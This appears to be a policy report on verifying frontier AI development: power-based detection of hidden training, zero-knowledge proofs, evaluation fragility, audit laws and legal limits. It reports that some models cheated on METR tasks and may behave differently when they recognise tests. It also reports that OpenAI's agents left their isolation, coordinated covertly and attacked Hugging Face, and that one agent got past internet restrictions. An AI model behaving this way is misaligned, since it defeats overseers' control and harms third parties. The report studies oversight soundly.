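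Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the declared work and had a program flag everything else, rather than teaching it what training looks like. The program found all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. With this approach, the auditor doesn't have to guess how a developer will disguise its training.

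However, the method depends on a clean reference recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of reference data, the program missed all the training in one test run and raised no extra alarms on honest work. An auditor who let the developer supply the reference might therefore never notice that it was contaminated. Kimpson also used a single chip and a small model, and he did not test the method against a developer that adapts its disguise to the detector.

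In practice, an auditor is more likely to have a power meter on a whole building than on every chip. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs using two meter readings a second.

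Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector in short observations. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. That would be a strong deterrent, but the power readings were simulated, so the result still needs testing in a real data center.

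#### Measuring how much work ran

Estimating from power use how many operations the chips performed is much harder, because some operations use far more energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. The energy depends on how many bits each number has, and even on which numbers the chip multiplies. A developer could run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

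They express the most that a developer could hide as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. It is the smaller of two limits, where h is the share of that capacity the declared work uses:

energy limit = h × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ energy per hidden operation + idle allowance

capacity limit = (1 − h) × speed in the hidden format ÷ speed in the declared format

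Suppose the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. A declared operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, a difference of 1.09, and a hidden one takes at least 0.51. The idle allowance, which covers uncertainty about the chip's idle power, adds 0.26 to the energy limit. The worst case occurs when h, the share of the chip's capacity used by declared work, is 42%. The energy limit is then 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's normal 16-bit capacity.

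This figure is an upper limit because it assumes the developer can have every advantage at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hides at least 41%. If the auditor can also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the upper limit falls to 5.9%.

If the 5.9% figure also held for H100s, a developer with 50,000 of them could hide about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although well below the 10^26 threshold in US laws. Power readings can support an audit, but they aren't enough on their own to certify that a developer stayed below either threshold.

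### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the weights or data. The auditor would not need to re-run the calculation or trust the developer's chips. The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof.

These systems have quickly become faster. *Sable* (2026) compares them by the time they need per parameter and token. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on an A100. FlashProve, from 2026, needs 0.56 picoseconds on an H100, and it also hides the weights. Part of the improvement comes from the faster chip.

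At FlashProve's rate, one H100 would take about nine minutes to prove a 1,000-token answer from a model that uses a trillion parameters per token. Producing the answer takes the equivalent of about five seconds of one chip's time at 40% utilization, so the proof takes about 110 times as long. That may be acceptable for occasional checks, but not for every answer a popular service gives.

Proving a whole training run would take too much computation to be practical. Heron's pre-training used 11.7 trillion tokens. Proving only the model's predictions on those tokens, without the weight updates, would take 32,500 H100s more than six years, or about 37 times the chip time of the pre-training.

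Developers could instead prove a few randomly chosen pieces of the training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. For a sample of 512 tokens, proving the operations the proof covers took 16 to 131 seconds. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to each version of a trillion-parameter model's weights would take about a day and a half.

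Sampling takes far less time than a full proof if the developer reveals a little information. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to every intermediate value in a calculation and then reveals a small selection. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. But the method shows the checker some of the weights and, like any sampling method, can miss an isolated false value.

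A perfect proof still covers only the calculation. Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of this kind with little computation. If the developer commits to the wrong weights, it can still produce a valid proof that those weights gave the answer. The auditor therefore also needs a training log and a matching fingerprint to know that the weights are Heron's.

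### Why test results are fragile evidence

Even if all these records agree and the auditor is sure the testers had the real Heron, the test score may be a poor guide to what the model can do, because it also depends on how the testers ran the test.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. Both scores are genuine, but a law that applied to models scoring above 80% would cover this one only if it was tested with the second harness.

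The standard harness is better for comparing models because every developer gets the same one. The higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, since people who misuse a model will also look for the tools that make it most capable. A report that gives only one score and doesn't describe the harness is of little use for either purpose.

The scoring rules can matter even more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes gives a higher figure than counting them as failures. Either choice is defensible, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task but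 may have shown that it can exploit flaws in software. METR did not consider the figures robust.

An auditor therefore needs more than a score. A useful evaluation report would include the fingerprint of the weights, the harness and tools, the compute allowed for each attempt, the number of attempts and the rule for scoring attempts that cheated. With full transcripts, the auditor could also rescore the attempts under a different rule. A developer could report only the 11.3 hours without lying, but an auditor with the transcripts could see how much that figure depended on the rule.

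Models can also recognize tests, for example from artificial-looking files or an implausible scenario, and may then behave more cautiously than they would with real users. Repeating the test won't reveal this, because the model can recognize it again. Tests that closely resemble real use help, as do records of how the model behaves after release.

Knowing what data a model was trained on also helps an auditor choose better tests, as Choi and colleagues point out. If Heron was trained on a lot of material about breaking into computers but did badly on a hacking test, the auditor would have good reason to test it again with a different harness and new tasks.

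## Who audits, with what access and what consequences

An auditor who has Heron's training log, fingerprint and test transcripts still needs to know which question to answer: whether the developer followed its own safety framework, whether that framework is good enough, or whether Heron itself is safe enough to use. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an outsider answer the first question every year. The other two are harder, and US law does not yet require a developer to let an outsider answer them.

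### From keeping promises to being safe

Suppose Heron's developer has published a framework with a rule on biological weapons. Under the rule, the developer will test every new model before release. If a model correctly answers more than 80% of a set of expert questions, the developer will hold it back until its safeguards reliably block dangerous requests.

Heron scores 74%, and the developer releases it. To check that the developer followed its framework, the auditor needs the test report, the model's fingerprint and the release date. With these and a few interviews, she can confirm that the developer tested the right model in time.

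It is harder to judge whether 80% is a sensible limit. A model that scores 74% may already greatly help someone with some training in biology. The auditor would have to know how the developer chose the questions, how experts and beginners score on them, and how well the developer's safeguards work. She would also need to know enough biology to disagree with the developer.

The auditor needs access to Heron itself to judge whether the model is safe enough. She would test it with and without its safeguards, try different harnesses, and look at how the developer's employees use it. Tests can't determine how much risk is acceptable, so someone then has to decide that.

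| Question | Main evidence | Access needed | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Test reports, release decisions, interviews | Documents and staff | A framework that promises too little |
| Is the framework adequate? | Research on threats, test methods, full transcripts, security reviews | Unredacted results and technical staff | A danger particular to this model |
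| Is the model safe enough? | The auditor's own tests, records of internal and public use | The model, including a version without safeguards | Abilities that no tester managed to bring out |

An audit that covers only the first question rewards developers for promising less, because a vague framework is easier to follow. A public body in New York will examine the second question. The state's new center at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will help it review developers' frameworks, The Paypers reported. The center will also evaluate advanced AI systems itself. But if the center could test only the public version of Heron, the safeguards might keep it from confirming that the model scored 74%.

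### What each regime requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor must state whether the developer complied and make recommendations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That is fair, although the auditor will verify only that the developer met its duties, which doesn't establish that its models are safe.

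California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 (reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the system voluntary.

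An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant in such a case but not conclusive. This protects victims when an audit was too lenient, but it gives developers much less to gain from one.

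The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, auditors must join a public registry before selling or conducting audits of the controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Their reports must disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access they were given. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the registry after giving them a chance to correct or contest the problem.

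#### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create two kinds of audit. Large developers would hire a third party each year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department, which would assess whether their frameworks and precautions were adequate. The second assessment would also cover models they use only internally.

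The standard for adequacy is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the verifier has to answer the second question and much of the third. The bill includes no method for weighing, say, faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths. Verifiers would propose their own when they applied for a license, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about Heron from the same evidence.

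Each assessment, due at least every six months, would follow a fixed sequence:

1. The verifier sends its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will carry out any recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends Commerce a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes a redacted version of the report.

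If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The bill is not close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. Lau and colleagues reported that by December 1 his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him.

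#### Anthropic's draft, the White House Accord and the EU

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models, and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

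The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed it on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

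The European Union relies on a public authority, the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can therefore pursue all three questions, but it doesn't have to examine every model, whereas the Illinois audit happens every year.

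| Regime | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | Who gets the report | What may follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | What the act's access rules allow | Developer, with duties to report and publish results | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | What the developer agrees to show | Developer | No automatic penalty, but a court may consider the audit |
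| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | All reasonably necessary records, staff and systems | Developer, then Commerce and, with redactions, the public | Fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer, from firms with a federal license | The same, including records of internal use | Commerce and the developer at once | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
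| Anthropic's draft | Not specified in the summary, but the evaluator must register with Commerce | The developer and its models | Commerce, within 72 hours for an imminent risk | Commerce may ask a judge to halt the model |
| White House Accord | Company | What the company allows | No legal duty to report to the government | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Commission chooses its own staff or outside experts | Documents, the model and its source code | Commission | Fine, required safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

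### Who is qualified, and who pays

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) says the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 on similar grounds, arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a registry without them would encourage inconsistent audits, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. A supporter at the same hearing compared the bill to financial auditing, which he said businesses could not work without.

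The comparison with accounting works best for the first of the three questions. Accountants already check whether companies follow their own procedures, and AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. But an accountant usually can't tell whether a hacking test brought out Heron's full ability. Testing organizations such as METR have that expertise but employ fewer people than accounting firms. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it, so an accounting firm could lead the work and hire specialists to test the model.

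Illinois audits begin a year before California's registry has to open, and California's criteria for expert verifiers may not exist until the day Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. The first auditors will therefore be developing their methods while they audit.

Under the US laws and the FRONTIER Act, the developer also chooses and pays its auditor. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for compliance audits forbid making the fee depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. These rules stop the most obvious form of bribery, but an auditor still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

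Past and future jobs can also influence auditors. AB 1405 bars an individual from auditing a company where she had a major role in the subject of the audit in the past 12 months, and from negotiating for a job there during the audit. An earlier version also banned auditors from joining the company for a year afterward, but legislators removed this. An auditor could therefore sign Heron's report on Friday, start discussing a job with the developer on Saturday, and work there the following month. A long ban might have discouraged people from becoming auditors when there are already so few specialists, but some delay would make the report easier to trust.

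Access also creates friction between auditors and developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The current bill would let a developer require its compliance auditor to work on the premises and ban her from copying documents or taking notes. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to defend her conclusions later. A developer's restrictions on a licensed verifier, by contrast, must be reasonable and narrow, and the verifier must describe any important limitation in its report.

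### Whether a few verifiers would become a bottleneck

If the government licenses only a few verifiers, developers may have to wait for them. An opinion newsletter, amuse on X, compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. It argues that large companies could withstand the delay but a laboratory with 12 engineers could not.

The FRONTIER Act's text makes this less likely than the comparison suggests. As the newsletter acknowledges, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. They would not have to wait for the verifier's approval before releasing a model. The first deadline would fall a year after Commerce licensed a verifier able to take on a client, so the duty could not begin before a verifier was available.

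A shortage of verifiers could still be expensive for a company that became very large later, because it would have only 90 days to hire one. If hiring took nine months, the company would be about 180 days late, and at $1 million a day the fines could reach $180 million. That is less than 2% of the $10 billion it must have spent to qualify as very large. The danger would be much greater if Congress later made a favorable assessment a condition of release.

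A small market would also threaten verifiers' independence. If six companies needed verifiers and three firms had licenses, each firm might have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income from this work. More verifiers would reduce that dependence but make it easier for a developer to shop for a lenient one.

The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence. The newsletter proposes earlier remedies, such as publishing waiting times, giving developers written reasons for a bad assessment, and letting them take valid evidence from one verifier to another. The last of these would help most, because a new verifier could check previous tests instead of repeating all of them.

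### Government reviewers or licensed private ones

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. According to the same newsletter, he has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. His position has merit because a government reviewer doesn't depend on the developer for income, may have secret intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to build, and works for the authority that can act on the result.

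The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues for licensed private verifiers because the industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government. The Commerce Department would set the standards and intervene only when a risk was imminent. Fathom, which promotes this model, adds that competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, while the government could revoke the license of any verifier whose work failed.

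The argument that government lacks the capacity to audit AI companies is strong for now. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire less than four months before its law takes effect, and a federal office would compete with AI companies for the same experts. Government review can also go wrong for political reasons, and a company has no other reviewer to turn to if the only one treats it unfairly.

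The threat of losing a license is less convincing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its license if models it had approved failed to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its license for many years before an accident exposed it. The bill would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Immunity may persuade more firms to enter the market, but it removes another reason to be careful.

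Commerce could test verifiers without waiting for an accident. The bill would let it order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a finding, so officials could pick a few reports each year and have a second verifier repeat the work. They could also assign verifiers to developers instead of letting developers choose, though Congress would have to change the bill to require this. Gottheimer objects to relying on private audits alone, and regular repeat assessments under government control would partly answer that objection.

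### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On July 11–13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. No US law then required OpenAI to let an outside auditor investigate, but METR published findings on August 26, the same day as reports by OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

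In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

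These findings rest on different kinds of evidence. An investigator can count messages and participants from the agents' logs, and anyone with the same logs can repeat the count. To infer a motive, she has to read the agents' written reasoning. That text can be incomplete or misleading about why a model acted, so METR was right to be cautious about it.

Records of the agents' messages and reasoning come from the developer's systems, and an outsider can't tell from the records alone whether the developer has supplied all of them. An auditor could use Hugging Face's server logs to confirm what the agents did there, but not to find out whether agents in another test had also escaped their limits. To rule that out, the auditor would have to account for every test OpenAI ran, using the kinds of power and network records that can expose undeclared work.

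METR also could not impose a penalty. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in part of its training on August 18, eight days before METR's report. On September 20, another OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused more of its work, again by its own decision.

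Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could see such problems sooner. Dario Amodei proposed them on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for his company. An evaluator could watch tests as they happen, so the company would have less opportunity to choose which records she sees. But unless a law protects her position, the company can still limit her access or end the arrangement. Working alongside its staff every day may also make her less willing to criticize them.

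The FRONTIER Act would have given officials more information. The attack would probably have counted as a loss of control over a model, which a developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If OpenAI qualified as a very large developer under the bill, Commerce could also have ordered an extra assessment with access to unredacted records.

It is less clear that officials could have halted the model. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused losses on that scale. Officials would therefore have had to show that the attack pointed to much greater harm in the near future.

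### How a finding leads to a penalty

In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor's report would be useful evidence, but the attorney general would still have to bring the case. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, so reputational damage may matter more.

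Under the FRONTIER Act, an audit finding leads most clearly to a fine when a large developer has violated its own framework. Such a developer must comply with its framework, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. If Heron's developer released the model without running its biological test, 30 days of violation could cost $30 million.

A finding that the framework itself is inadequate would have less direct consequences. The developer must answer the verifier's recommendations and can be fined for failing to answer or for giving false information, but the bill does not expressly require it to make the corrections. Commerce may be able to add that requirement through its regulations, since the bill tells it to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report that it planned to do very little, and officials would have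 no obvious way to penalize it unless the risk was imminent.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order, which requires a written finding, would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating either order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day and, if willful, up to ten years in prison. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes these orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

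A developer could ask Commerce for a hearing on a provisional order, but could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. A company at the $5 billion revenue threshold earns about $205 million in 45 days, so a mistaken order could do serious damage before a judge saw it. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would instead have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before anything stopped. That protects developers better against error or political pressure, but the model could keep running while the judge considered the request. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, because the US government effectively suspended access to its Fable 5 model in June.

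Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it, even when no disaster is imminent. The Commission can fine a large company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring such a request or refusing access for an evaluation. But a recall works much better for a model that users reach over the internet than for one whose weights they have already downloaded.

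None of these regimes expressly ties a bad audit to the loss of chips or cloud service. BIS can cut off a data center's supply of new chips for violating export controls, but not for failing a safety audit. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because an emergency order would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. If Commerce sent the order to Heron's cloud provider and the provider knowingly kept running the model, it might face the same fine of $10 million a day. The bill doesn't mention cloud providers, so a court would have to decide whether renting out chips counts as participation.

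The provider would also need a way to obey the order. It usually can't tell which of a customer's programs is Heron, so unless the developer cooperated, it would have to close the whole account, including services the order did not cover.

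## Legal limits within and across jurisdictions

Officials can demand records or order a cloud provider to close an account only if a law gives them that power. The biggest current US dispute over these powers concerns the November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips. For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told companies that renting out computing power was not an export.

### Whether BIS can regulate computing services

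The agency's power over chips comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A year before the new rule, BIS (2025) said the act authorizes it to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Renting out computing power doesn't obviously fit any of these. When a company asked about cloud computing, BIS (2009) replied that the export rules did not cover the service, so a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

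Supporters of the rule can reply that it regulates hardware rather than rentals. A seller needs a license to send chips to a data center that will use them in a forbidden way, and export law has long restricted goods by intended use. The 2009 opinion even contains a precedent. The United States had allowed the export of some computers on condition that nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, not use them, even over a network. BIS wrote that this condition still applied when the owner used the computers to sell a service, except in cloud systems where nobody could tell which machine served which user.

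This argument works well for a new shipment but is weaker when a provider in Johor, Malaysia, already owns 10,000 H100s and increases a Chinese customer's share from 757 chips to 758, exceeding the rule's limit. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer because the end use has changed. But no chip has moved or changed hands, and by that logic almost any new use of an exported machine could be a transfer. WilmerHale also points out that data centers already serving restricted companies must obtain a license, although the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the license would exempt them from.

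Critics can also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed the bill 369–22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items." Gabe Amo, a Democrat who supported the bill, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves room for BIS's reading. A court would probably give these remarks little weight, since they describe a law passed by an earlier Congress, but the agency's own change of position is harder to dismiss.

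It may be difficult to get a court to decide whether BIS has exceeded its powers. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. But that decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the 2018 export law exempts BIS's work from most of that act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company could argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, which courts rarely accept, or wait for BIS to impose a penalty and contest it.

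BIS is in a weaker position on past rentals. It claims that since October 2023 sellers have needed a license if a restricted company was the main remote user of a data center. But in May 2025 it issued a policy statement that treated training AI models for Chinese companies in foreign data centers as a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies could have read that statement to mean that large rentals required a license only for certain purposes. A company facing a penalty could cite *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), in which the Supreme Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters because the FCC had not given them fair notice.

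The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would settle the question for future rentals by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would no longer have to find that a transfer occurred, and could penalize a provider for giving access alone.

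The bill could also reach chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover. A Chinese company whose Shanghai office rents 5,000 H100s in Texas would fit the definition. Its Delaware subsidiary might not, because US export law generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as a US person. The bill does not ban anything by itself. BIS would have to write regulations and keep Congress informed about them. In June, Lawler offered the same text as an amendment to the House defense bill.

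### Live access to training logs

Even a clear statute has to comply with the Constitution. If New York ordered the developer of Heron, the hypothetical frontier model, to give the state's AI office a live feed of its training logs, the developer could object on several constitutional grounds.

#### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registries to police on demand. Hotel owners who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court held that owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before being penalized for refusing. A live feed of Heron's logs would not give the developer a chance to seek that review before handing over the data.

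The state could argue that AI development is a "closely regulated" industry. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), officials may inspect such businesses without a warrant if the inspections are necessary and the law limits their time, place and scope. But in *Patel* the Court noted that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. A developer would argue that a few years of state AI laws are not enough to add AI development to that list.

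New York would have a stronger legal position if it required the developer to keep the logs, then requested specific parts and let a judge hear any objection before a penalty applied. The delay need not weaken the evidence. If the developer has already given the office hashes of the log files, the office can detect any changes made to them during the dispute.

A developer's rights are less of an obstacle when a cloud provider holds the records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's own records of his account, and a chip-rental bill looks similar. The provider can still object on its own behalf. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City ordinance that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on their listings every month. But in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme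 Court upheld banks' duty to report large cash transactions. A law that required reports only on customers renting thousands of chips would resemble the bank rule more than the Airbnb one.

#### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. The leading case on commercial disclosures, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts have disagreed about how far the case extends beyond advertising. Heron's chip count and compute total are factual, but a statement about whether Heron could cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion.

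That distinction decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law requiring social media platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A developer could use the decision to challenge a requirement to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The decision would be less useful against the live feed, because the logs are mostly machine records and only officials would see them.

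An order to write software also raises a free speech question. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple help it open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple argued, among other things, that forcing it to write code would be compelled speech. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so the court never ruled. Nvidia could make the same argument if Congress ordered it to write firmware for location checks. That argument seems weaker because governments routinely require safety features in products and Nvidia could comply without expressing any view.

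#### Trade secrets

A competitor could learn from Heron's logs which data, settings and training methods worked. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for destroying them. The outcome depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. Later disclosure could be a taking if the law had guaranteed confidentiality, but not if the company knew that officials might disclose the data and accepted that risk in return for permission to sell its product.

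New York could therefore read the logs without paying if it kept them secret. Publishing them would be much riskier, even if the state warned companies beforehand. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The state had argued that companies accepted publication by choosing to sell there, but the court did not consider permission to sell cigarettes a sufficient benefit in return.

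If a federal agency held the logs, the Trade Secrets Act would make it a crime for its employees to disclose them without legal authority, but punishing a leak wouldn't restore the secret. The safest course is to collect less. Bernabei and colleagues would limit reports from chips to a few facts, such as whether training had passed a compute threshold, and would exclude the training data.

#### Federal override of state laws

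Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. Under *Arizona v. United States* (2012), this happens mainly when Congress says so, when Congress regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for states, or when the state law conflicts with the federal one. A federal act that barred states from regulating frontier models would end New York's demand for Heron's logs, however carefully the state had written it.

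The president can't override state AI laws alone. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, but the task force still has to persuade judges that a particular state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. It could argue, for example, that New York is regulating training that takes place in Texas. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, although most of the farms it affected were elsewhere.

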